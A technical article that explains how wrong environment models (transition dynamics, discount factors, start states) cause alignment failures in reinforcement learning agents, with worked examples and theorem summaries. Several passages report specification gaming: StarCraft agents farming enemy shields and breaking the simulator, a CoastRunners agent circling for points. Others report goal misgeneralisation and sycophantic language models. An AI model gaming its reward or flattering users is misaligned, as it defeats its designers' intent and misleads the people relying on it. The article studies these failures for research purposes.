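# Alignment failures from a wrong environment model: transition dynamics, discounting and start states

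## What an environment model contains and how it can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical reward. Designers often train the agent outside the setting where it will be used, in a simulator, a game, a set of practice tasks or a learned prediction of how the world responds. Each of these is an environment model, which specifies what follows from each action, how far ahead consequences count and in which situations the agent starts. If the model is wrong, an agent can do harm even when its reward is correct, because the behaviour that earns the most reward in the model may earn little in reality.

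Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, usually attribute failures to errors in the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, a designer's preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy reward that only approximates them. Assuming instead that the reward is correct and the environment model is wrong isolates the failures caused by the model.

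### The parts of a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical form of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. It has these parts:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself, and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), also called the dynamics, which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s;
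- a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such step;
- a start-state distribution p₀, the probabilities of the situations in which an episode begins;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state or, in the most general case, after each history. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t. The value of a state is the policy's return when the episode begins there. Regret is the return of the best policy in an environment minus the return of the policy being evaluated.

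The discount factor γ sets the horizon at roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Other problems have a hard horizon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks that last a fixed number of steps from episodic tasks, which stop when the agent reaches a terminal state.

To find the best policy, a planner solves the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of its successors:

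v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], with the sum over all s′.

Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, with finitely many states and actions, the solution always yields a uniformly optimal policy, one that is best for every start-state distribution. The equation includes the dynamics P and the discount factor γ but not the start-state distribution p₀. An error in P or γ can therefore lead even a perfect planner to a suboptimal policy, but an error in p₀ cannot, as long as the planner solves for every state.

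The proxy environment is the MDP used for training or planning, and the true environment is the one in which the agent acts. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) writes p̂ for the transition probabilities of the training environment and p* for the unknown true ones. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues study pairs of environments that share states, actions, reward and start-state distribution and differ only in their dynamics. Their example is aggressive driving, which may work well on a dry racetrack but fail catastrophically on an icy road.

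### A delivery robot

To illustrate each error, suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a river. Taking the bridge gives an immediate reward of 10 if the crossing succeeds, which happens with probability p, and −20 if it fails. The road always works and gives a reward of 8 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the road has a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The bridge has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20, so the bridge is better only if p is above about 0.907.

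The transition dynamics can be wrong. The simulator sets p, the probability of crossing the bridge safely, to 0.95, which makes the bridge worth 8.5, so the robot learns to take it. On the real bridge p is 0.8 and the same choice is worth 4, a regret of 3.2. The reward is correct, including the −20 for a fall, but the simulator makes falls a quarter as likely as they really are.

The planner's discount factor can also be wrong. If p is 0.9 in both the model and reality, the bridge is worth 7 and the road is slightly better. A planner that uses a discount factor of 0.5 values the road at only 4 and picks the bridge, as it would with any discount factor below 0.875. The regret is only 0.2, but the robot now fails on one trip in ten, whereas it would never fail on the road.

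The model can also have the wrong start states. In this case p is 0.95 in both environments, but a sign beside the real bridge sometimes reads "closed", and driving on anyway always yields −20. The bridge is open in every training episode, so a policy that ignores the sign and a policy that obeys it both average 8.5 in training. In the real environment, half of the episodes begin with the bridge closed, so obeying the sign averages 7.85 and ignoring it averages −5.75. The policy that ignores the sign therefore has a regret of 13.6, by far the largest of the three, although it had no regret in training.

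A planner with an accurate description of the closed bridge would have avoided this last loss by solving the Bellman equation for the closed state too. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a method that plans afresh for each episode. The method does not need the start-state distribution because its policy is optimal at every state. Grand-Clément adds that a policy that is optimal only for one start-state distribution may act badly in states that the distribution never leads to. Agents that learn from experience are at risk of this because they improve their policies in the states they have visited.

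### Folding all three errors into the transitions

Two additions to the model turn the three errors into errors of one kind. One is a dummy first state, which replaces the start-state distribution. Every episode begins there, and the agent moves to state s with probability p₀(s), whatever action it takes. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* uses the same device in hidden Markov models, which are related to MDPs but have no actions. There, the transitions out of an entry state replace the initial distribution.

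The discount factor becomes a risk that the episode ends. After each step, once the agent has collected that step's reward, the process stops with probability 1 − γ and moves to an end state that pays nothing for ever. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) calls this a cemetery state. The chance that the process is still running after t steps is γᵗ, so the plain sum of rewards in the enlarged process has the same expected value as the discounted sum in the original. *Examining Average and Discounted Reward Optimality Criteria in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces this identity to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on MDPs. The enlarged process has these transitions:

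| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| dummy first state | state s | p₀(s) |
| state s, after action a | state s′ | γ P(s, a, s′) |
| state s, after action a | end state | 1 − γ |
| end state | end state | 1 |

A robot that plans with a discount factor of 0.5 when the correct value is 0.9 is using a model in which half of all road trips end before payment, when in fact one in ten does. If the robot trains only with the bridge open, its model includes only one of the two real transitions out of the dummy start state.

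The errors still differ in which states they affect and how. Wrong dynamics can affect only one state, and wrong start states affect only the dummy state. A wrong discount factor changes every ordinary state in the same proportion. This matters for robust methods that guard against a set of possible transition probabilities and let the error in each state vary separately.

Some papers treat the discount factor as part of the task rather than the environment. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) assigns states, actions and dynamics to the environment, and reward and discount to the task. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise adds reward and discount to a process that already has dynamics and a start-state distribution. White also shows that changing the discount can change behavior even when dynamics and rewards are fixed.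 In a simulated taxi problem, a discount of 0.1 on the step that picks up the passenger gave the best route, with a total reward of −7.7. A discount of 0 on that step gave a slightly worse route, at −8. When the discount of 0 was attached to the state instead, so that it applied whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, the taxi stayed around that point indefinitely and never delivered the passenger.

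Which view is right depends on what the discount factor stands for. If it stands for how much people prefer early rewards, planning with a different factor is a mistake about their preferences. If it stands for the chance that the work will be cut short, it is a fact about the world that engineers can estimate. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) takes a process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a discount factor of about 0.999998. In practice, people often choose a factor below 1 because it keeps the sum of rewards finite and lets algorithms converge. A factor chosen for that reason need not match anyone's preferences or any real risk, and it is the most likely to be wrong under either interpretation.

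Interpreting discounting as a risk of ending also has a limit, because, as *Examining Average and Discounted Reward Optimality Criteria* notes, a constant γ may misdescribe cases where the ending depends on states or actions. For example, no single discount factor can express that a robot ends its own working life if it wrecks itself on the bridge.

### Three routes to failure

A wrong environment model can do its damage at different points, and the delivery robot has so far illustrated two of them.

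**Planning in a wrong model.** The agent computes the best policy for the proxy environment and carries it out in the true one. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent with a fixed utility function and a set of candidate world models, none of which matches reality. The agent settles on the candidates that best fit the data from its own actions, then takes the action that scores highest under them. Some actions produce data that keep justifying the same action, so the agent can repeat them indefinitely. The robot can get stuck in a related way. If it puts p at 0.8 when the truth is 0.95, it always takes the road, gathers no evidence about the bridge and forgoes 1.3 on every trip. Overestimating p is easier to correct if the robot keeps learning, because it takes the bridge and observes the falls. Xu and colleagues apply their theory to language models that flatter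 their users, and report that experiments on six model families confirm its predictions. However, the feedback in that application is itself imperfect or biased, so it is not a clean case of a right reward and a wrong model.

An agent may have no explicit environment model and still learn a policy that extends badly beyond training. The proxy environment shapes the policy, which must then produce some action in situations that training never covered. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the training evidence can be insufficient because several reward functions can agree with the intended one throughout training and differ only afterwards. For example, "cross the bridge" and "cross the bridge if it is open" give the same rewards if the bridge is always open in training, so which goal the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm and the network's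 inductive biases. This failure can occur even when the designers specified the reward perfectly.

A wrong environment model can lead a machine to infer the wrong reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behaviour, which requires an assumption about which policy a person with a given reward would follow. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption a behavioural model, and it includes a model of the environment. Suppose a human courier knows that p is 0.8 and correctly chooses the road. An observer who believes p is 0.95 calculates that the bridge would have been worth 1.3 more, and concludes that the courier has a preference for the road worth at least that much. A robot given this inferred preference will then avoid bridges that are safe. *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain*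 (2021) addresses a practical version of this problem, in which the demonstrations come from an environment with different dynamics, by adding an explicit term for that difference when learning the reward.

Rewards learned from human ratings carry a similar risk. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an output and s is a feature that was only correlated with acceptability in the rating data. If s and q are no longer correlated in deployment, optimising the learned reward can favour outputs with high s and low q.

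### Incompetence and unintended ends

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts incompetently outside its training conditions, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently advances some high-level goal other than the intended one. An agent that learned to collect keys for opening boxes shows goal misgeneralisation if it keeps collecting them long after it has enough.

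They give a practical reason for the distinction. If an agent plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model, improving the transition model will probably reduce its blunders. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. The delivery robot that had p at 0.95 switches to the road once it has the correct figure. A robot whose goal was to be on the bridge would use better knowledge of the river to get there more reliably, whether or not there was a closed sign.

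Imperfect behaviour does not show that an agent lacks an aim. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists reasons why an agent that intends to reach some outcome may still stray from the best path: its training stopped too early, it is trading that outcome off against others, or it trained in an MDP slightly different from the real one. The robot on the weak bridge is an example of the third, since it pursues the intended outcome by a method that would work in a slightly different environment.

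Agents that exploit a faulty simulator are harder to classify. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers. It separates agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of the training environment, but warns that its categories overlap. In one account, agents learning to fight battles in the game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging the enemy, so they let enemy shields recover in order to damage them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found ways to break the simulator itself. Such agents are highly competent in the proxy environment, but that doesn't show whether they would be competent in any other.

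### The objection that these are reward errors in disguise

The robot that takes a weak bridge behaves just like a robot with an accurate model and too mild a penalty for falling, so behaviour alone can never establish that the reward was right and the model wrong. Some reward can always explain the behaviour, because any policy is optimal for some reward. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) relays the argument that a reward that is the same for everything makes every policy optimal. The reward doesn't have to be constant, since a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else would also make that policy optimal.

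*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching reinforcement learning, reports a confusion of this sort. In its experiments, the agent received a reward for falling into a pit. The pit becomes the best choice when that reward exceeds 7.774. At +20, the agent learned to seek the pit in all 10 runs, which was correct behaviour under a bad reward. At +5, the pit was not the best choice, but an insufficiently trained agent still went for it, and this was at first mistaken for a reward problem too. Calculating the best policy for the reward as written separated the two cases. The same check works for environment models. If the best policy for the stated reward under the true transition probabilities is the one people wanted, the reward is not to blame. This requires knowing the true probabilities, or at least having a good estimate of them.

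Eysenbach and colleagues supply a better argument for the objection than the trivial rewards do, since they repair a dynamics error by changing the reward. Their method trains in the simulator and adds to the reward of each transition the term

Δr = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a),

where the source is the simulator and the target is the real environment. Transitions that are likely in the simulator and unlikely in reality incur a penalty. If a wall blocks the way in reality and is absent from the simulator, the penalty for passing through it is large, and the agent learns to go round. They prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal in the target, up to a loss that grows with the largest possible return and with the mismatch between the environments.

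The equivalence is only approximate. For the robot, with p at 0.95 in the simulator and 0.8 in reality, the correction is about −0.17 for a success and +1.39 for a fall, an average of −0.09. The bridge's value falls from 8.5 to 8.4, which is still higher than the road's. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) found more generally that modifying the reward alone yields a policy that is sub-optimal in the target domain, and it adds a stage of imitation learning as a remedy. Reward modification remains in use, and one variant of *DADiff* (2026) penalises source-domain rewards according to how much the source and target dynamics differ.

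Other reward values do correct the robot's choice. If the simulator gave 8.42 for a success and −80 for a fall, the bridge would be worth 4 there, its true value. But nobody can work out those values without knowing the true p, and they are right only for that one faulty simulator. Once engineers correct the simulator's p to 0.8, the bridge will be worth about −9.3 under the altered rewards. If they later strengthen the real bridge so that p rises to 0.95, and update the simulator to match, the robot will still refuse to cross. The original reward needs no change in either case. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues also depends on information about the world. It needs some experience in the target environment, and every transition that is possible there must also be possible in the simulator.

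In real systems, it can be hard to distinguish a wrong reward from a wrong environment model. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, count simulator bugs among the causes of specification gaming, which most people associate with bad rewards. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that repeatedly circled a lagoon to hit the same three targets, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The score was a poor reward for racing, but the agent would probably not have circled on a course without the lagoon, so a designer could have fixed the behaviour by changing either the reward or the course. In the bridge example, the reward already gives the right answer for every value of p, so only p needs correcting.

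## Theorems on wrong transition probabilities

If the reward is right and only the transition probabilities are wrong, the size of the error limits how much return an agent can lose. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* while designing an agent that explores an unknown MDP. They needed to know how often the agent must try each action in a state before its estimates are good enough for planning. Their version limits the error in each transition probability, and the error it tolerates shrinks with the square of the number of states. Later versions measure the error over all next states together, which gives a simpler bound.

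### The simulation lemma

For each state and action, take the absolute difference between the true and the modelled probability of every next state, and add up these differences. The sum is the L1 error. Suppose that it never exceeds ε. An ε of 0.01 means that the model puts at most half a percentage point of probability on the wrong next states. Suppose also that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so that every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If V is a policy's value in the true environment and V̂ its value in the model, then in every state

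|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which is V = r + γPV in the true environment and V̂ = r + γP̂V̂ in the model. P and P̂ are the tables of transition probabilities under that policy. Subtracting one equation from the other and regrouping gives

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

The first term is the error from using the wrong transition probabilities for one step. Each row of P − P̂ sums to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every entry of V leaves this term unchanged. If that constant is the midpoint 1/(2(1 − γ)), every resulting entry has absolute value at most 1/(2(1 − γ)), and the first term is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The second term is a discounted average of later errors, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest error in any state. So D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the bound.

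The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the bound because the agent can take a wrong step at any time, and one wrong step can lose all future reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the error is 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

The lemma compares one policy in two environments. A planner's loss compares two policies in the true environment: the best one, and the one that is best in the model. It splits exactly into three parts:

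loss = [V(best) − V̂(best)] + [V̂(best) − V̂(chosen)] + [V̂(chosen) − V(chosen)].

The middle part is never positive, because the planner chose the policy with the highest value in the model. Each of the other two parts is at most the simulation lemma's bound, so the loss is at most twice that bound, or 99 out of 100 in the example. In the delivery robot's model, the bridge is 95% safe, but it is really 80% safe. The model's value for the road is correct, its value for the bridge is 4.5 too high, and the bridge's value in the model is 1.3 higher than the road's. The loss is 0 − 1.3 + 4.5 = 3.2.

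Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual bound is often much too high. Its proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε of probability at every step, so that after t steps the total can reach tε, although two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2. They track the overlap between the true and the modelled distribution over states instead. At least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ of it remains after t steps, which at ε = 0.01 is still 61% after 100 steps. This leads to the bound

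|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

which no general bound can improve on. For γ = 0.99 the two compare as follows:

| L1 error ε | Usual bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

When ε is above about 0.02, the usual bound exceeds the whole range of possible values and so carries no information. The tighter bound still permits very large errors. Lobel and Parr use an example to show that it is exact. In reality, their process earns 1 per step forever, but in the model it has a chance of ε/2 per step of moving to a state that earns nothing. At ε = 0.01, the true value is 100 and the modelled value is 66.9.

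Adding a choice to this example produces a real loss. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and the agent can run it gently or hard:

| Action | True chance of breaking per step | Chance in the model | True value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gently | 0 | 0.5% | 100 | 66.9 |
| hard | 1% | 0.5% | 50.3 | 66.9 |

The L1 error is only 0.01 for either action, but the model no longer distinguishes them. A planner that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 49.7, half the maximum possible return.

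### Errors that do not matter

Most errors of a given size do far less damage than this. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, writes the lemma as an exact identity:

Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V,

where Q is the value of taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards. The product (P − P̂)V is the amount by which the error changes the expected value of the next state. The inverse matrix adds up these amounts, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the model. An error has no effect in states that the policy does not reach there, or if it only shifts probability between states of equal value, and errors of opposite sign can cancel. The general bound is far too pessimistic in all these cases.

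In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested how much the location of a model's errors matters. In their grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them are irrelevant to the task. When they added noise only to the irrelevant numbers, a planner using the model reached the goal in 97% of episodes, the same as with a perfect model. When they put most of the noise on the relevant numbers, success fell to 37%, although the total prediction error differed by only 1%. Over 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers alone.

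However, that second measure is not a dependable test of a learned model. Most of the 55 were artificial models with added noise, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven that were trained on data. Averages can also hide an error that makes the planner fail. Another model, trained on 12,000 random moves that rarely included picking up the key, failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key afterwards. The door therefore stayed shut in simulation, and the planner never reached the goal, although the model's total error was no larger than that of models with 97% success.

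### Why the chosen policy looks better than it is

Optimisation makes harmful errors more likely to matter. A planner ranks policies by their value in the model, so an overestimated policy has a better chance of coming first than an underestimated one.

Suppose that 100 policies are equally good and that the model's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest will be about 2.5 too high on average. With 1,000 policies, it will be about 3.2 too high. The planner loses nothing by choosing the policy with the highest estimate, since all the policies are equally good, but that policy's value will be lower than estimated. If we add to the 100 policies one that is better by 2, and the model estimates its value exactly, the planner will still pass it over about nine times out of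 ten, because at least one of the other 100 estimates will usually be higher.

In a real model, policies that use the same transitions share the same errors, so there are fewer independent chances for a policy's value to be overestimated by luck. But errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, so policies that visit unfamiliar states have the most variable value estimates and a better chance of being ranked highest.

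### Planner overfitting

A statistical model overfits when it matches accidental features of its training data and so does worse on new data. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the equivalent in planning, where a policy fits the errors of the environment model. They consider a planner that may choose only from a restricted set of policies, and prove that

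loss ≤ (loss from the restriction itself) + 2 × (largest value error of any policy in the set).

Enlarging the set of policies can only lower the first term and raise the second. If the model comes from n observations of each action in each state, their upper bound on the second term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies and shrinks with the square root of n. If each policy's error were normally distributed, the highest error would grow with the number of policies in much the same way.

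Their first experiments used random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and models estimated from 5 to 50 short trajectories. They had the planner choose plans for an agent that takes a fixed share of its actions at random, and so cannot follow a plan that depends on every modelled detail being right. An intermediate share of random actions gave the best results in the true environment, and the best share fell as the model improved. Lowering the planner's discount factor had a very similar effect. The worst-case theory gives little support for random actions, because at γ = 0.99 the paper's bound allows a loss of up to 92 points out of 100 when 10% of actions are random.

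In a second experiment they used 40,000 recorded episodes to train a neural network to predict the game Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently. They then optimised policies with 1 to 2,000 hidden units inside that network, averaging over 40 runs. Scores in the model kept rising with policy size, but scores in the actual game fell once the policy had more than about 250 units. The reward and the optimisation method stayed the same, so the growing gap came from the larger policies' greater ability to fit the faulty model.

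### States that only the model generates

A faulty model can also generate situations that never occur in reality. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from Shooter, a simple video game in which a ship fires bullets at three targets. The reward is −1 for each shot, 20 for hitting the centre of a target and 10 for any other hit. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of pixels around it. The patch is too small to include a bullet just below the target, so the model predicts a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

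The right reward for that image is unclear. A reward function can be correct in every state of the real game and still return any number for a state outside it. The "perfect" reward function in Talvitie's experiments identifies hits by proper explosions. The image contains none, so the function subtracts 1 for the simulated shot and adds nothing for the hit.

The usual bound on the value error adds the reward error in real states to a penalty for each wrong state that the model generates, as if every such state could cost the largest possible reward. Talvitie runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions, and compares the rewards step by step:

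value error ≤ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|, summed over the steps t = 1 to T of the simulation,

where sₜ is the real state, zₜ the model's state, R the true reward and R̂ the reward used in planning. The transition error no longer appears as a separate term. If the malformed explosion receives a reward of 20, it does no harm. This bound is never looser than the corresponding version of the usual one, but the proof requires a deterministic environment and simulated actions chosen without regard to the current state.

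The bound suggests training the reward function on the model's own states, each labelled with the reward that the real game gave at the same step. In the version of Shooter with the small patch, planning with the "perfect" reward function failed. The planner did about as well as with a perfect model when it used a reward function learned on the model's states and a transition model also trained on its own output. This qualifies the assumption that the reward is correct, because a reward function that is correct in the real world may still give the wrong rewards in a faulty model's states. Like the correction term of Eysenbach and colleagues, the learned reward function suits one particular faulty model and would need relearning if the model changed.

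### Exploiting learned world models

Many recent agents train largely inside a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict how an environment responds. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) call two transition models exploitable if some policy is strictly better than another under the first model and strictly worse under the second. The delivery robot's model is exploitable if it puts the bridge at 95% when the real figure is 80%, because this error reverses the ranking of bridge and road. If the real figure is 93%, the ranking stays the same and the model is not exploitable.

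They prove that such agreement is exceptional. If the agent can freely adjust its action probabilities within at least some small range, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because each model has, at each policy, a direction of adjustment in which value rises fastest. If the two models' directions differ at any policy, some small adjustment improves that policy under one model and worsens it under the other. The theorem still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

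The result bears on the objection that errors in the transition model are really reward errors. For any exploitable pair of transition models, Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a wrong reward that reverses the order of the same two policies in the true environment. The converse is false, because when rewards depend only on the action, a wrong reward can reverse the order of two policies that no wrong transition model could reverse. Their construction starts from two policies already known to be in the wrong order and guarantees the reversal of only those two, so it does not show how to replace a faulty model with an equivalent reward.

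A reversal may be too small to matter, so they also ask when both models can disagree by more than a tolerance τ. If δ is half the L1 error, this cannot happen as long as the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)] / 2.

They derive this "safe horizon" from Lobel and Parr's bound, and it too is exact. For an L1 error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the horizon is about 15 steps. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance would require an L1 error of about 0.0002, fifty times smaller.

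Within the safe horizon, the planner's loss is guaranteed to be at most 2τ, rather than τ, because the definition counts a reversal only if the two options differ clearly in value under both models. In the machine example, running the machine gently and running it hard have equal value under the faulty model, so that model is not exploitable at all, yet the planner can lose 49.7. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes world models that predict continuous camera images.

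Researchers who train robots in such video models nevertheless report the same kind of failure. In *WoVR* (2026), prediction errors build up over long simulated episodes until the model shows the robot succeeding at a task it would fail in reality, and training then reinforces the behavior that appeared to succeed. To limit these errors, *WoVR* starts some simulated episodes close to the critical moments, so the model has fewer steps to predict. *HaWMPO* (2026) keeps the long episodes but scores each one for signs of hallucination and reduces the influence of the worst segments on training.

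### Clumsy and purposeful failures

All of these theorems measure failure by lost return, so their bounds are the same whether the agent blunders or competently pursues the wrong goal, a distinction drawn by Ngo and colleagues.

In a second version of Wang and colleagues' grid world task, a colour signal determines which of two cells is the goal, and the other becomes a hazard that ends the episode with a reward of −1. When the colour signal in the agent's model was noisy, the success rate fell from 97% to 82%. In one recorded failure, the agent walked straight into the hazard, much as an agent with the wrong goal would. The agent whose model had not learned about picking up the key circled aimlessly in the first room and never succeeded. Both planners had the correct reward, so an accurate model would have sent either agent to the right cell.

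## Theorems on wrong discount factors and start states

The loss from wrong transition probabilities has an upper bound that shrinks as the error shrinks. The effect of a wrong discount factor is less gradual, because the best policy stays the same over a range of discount factors and then switches abruptly. A wrong start-state distribution doesn't affect a perfect planner, but it can make an agent that learns from experience perform much worse.

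### Switching and switching back

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two small examples in which an agent chooses once between a left and a right branch. In one, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives a reward of 200 four steps later. The right branch has a discounted value of 200γ⁴, so the agent should choose it for every γ above about 0.47.

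In the other, the left branch again pays 10 at once. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ²:

| Discount factor γ | Left | Right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | left |

The best choice switches near γ = 0.276 and switches back near 0.724. A very short-sighted agent gives little weight to the later payments, and for a far-sighted one they nearly cancel. Only an agent in between gives the gain substantial weight and the loss much less. If the true discount factor is 0.9, a planner that uses 0.5 moves right and has a regret of 5.5, while one that uses 0.1 makes the correct choice. Bringing the planner's discount factor closer to the true one can therefore make its behaviour worse.

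The best action can switch any number of times as the discount factor γ increases. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) constructs an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the other leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The chain is worth r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …, and the rewards can be chosen to make this polynomial cross 1 at any desired values of γ. Six states are enough for the best action to switch at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Such switches can also mislead an observer who infers another agent's goals using the wrong discount factor.

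### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold below 1 up to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. Raising the discount factor further above that threshold therefore never requires switching to a different policy.

The proof uses the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, v = r + γPv. Solving it by Cramer's rule gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values at a state is also such a ratio, so it is zero either everywhere or at only finitely many discount factors. With finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is a largest discount factor at which two policies' values cross. Above it, the policies' order at each state doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal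 as γ approaches 1. In the example with the −50, the largest crossing is at γ = 0.724, and going left is Blackwell-optimal.

If the true discount factor and the planner's are both above the last value at which the optimal policy changes, the difference between them does no harm. But engineers can rarely tell what that value is. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward ε per step, or walk H steps to a place where the reward is 1 per step. Walking is better only if γᴴ is greater than ε, so the discount factor γ must be above the H-th root of ε. With ε = 0.01, this threshold is 0.63 for a walk of 10 steps, 0.955 for 100 and 0.9954 for 1,000. A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore stays put when the walk is 1,000 steps, and gets a hundredth of the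 reward per step it could have had in the long run.

Knowing the threshold may not be enough either. With a walk of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.9955, walking is worth 2.44 and staying 2.22, out of a maximum of 222. An approximate planner with a tolerance of 1 could return either policy. This illustrates Denis's second point, that a policy can be within the allowed error of a Blackwell-optimal one and still have a much lower long-run average reward.

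Grand-Clément and Petrik give a general formula for a safe discount factor, which depends only on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the numbers in the model. The formula is so cautious that for three states, with probabilities and rewards given to one decimal place and rewards of at most 1, it requires a discount factor within about 4 × 10⁻⁵² of 1. They also correct the common misunderstanding that a discount factor is safe if a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at that value and all higher ones. Such a policy may be optimal from γ = 0.5 upwards while another policy ties with it at exactly 0.75, so a planner that uses 0.75 may return the wrong one. Every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal only above a second, possibly higher threshold, which they call the Blackwell discount factor.

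Blackwell optimality is also not always what people want. In the example with the −50, if the work has an even chance of ending at each step, the true discount factor is 0.5, so going right is correct and a planner that uses 0.99 chooses wrongly.

### A shorter horizon for a faulty model

So far we have assumed that the rest of the model is right. If the transition probabilities are wrong too, a planner may do better with a wrong discount factor than with the true one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguish γ_eval, the discount factor people use to judge the result, from γ, the one the planner uses to compute its policy.

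For a given reward function, the discount factor γ affects how many policies would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the planner takes the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, the set gains policies and never loses any. When γ is close to 1, the set contains at least Aˢ⁻² policies for s states and A actions, provided that the highest reward is not available in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A larger set gives the planner more ways to fit the model's errors.

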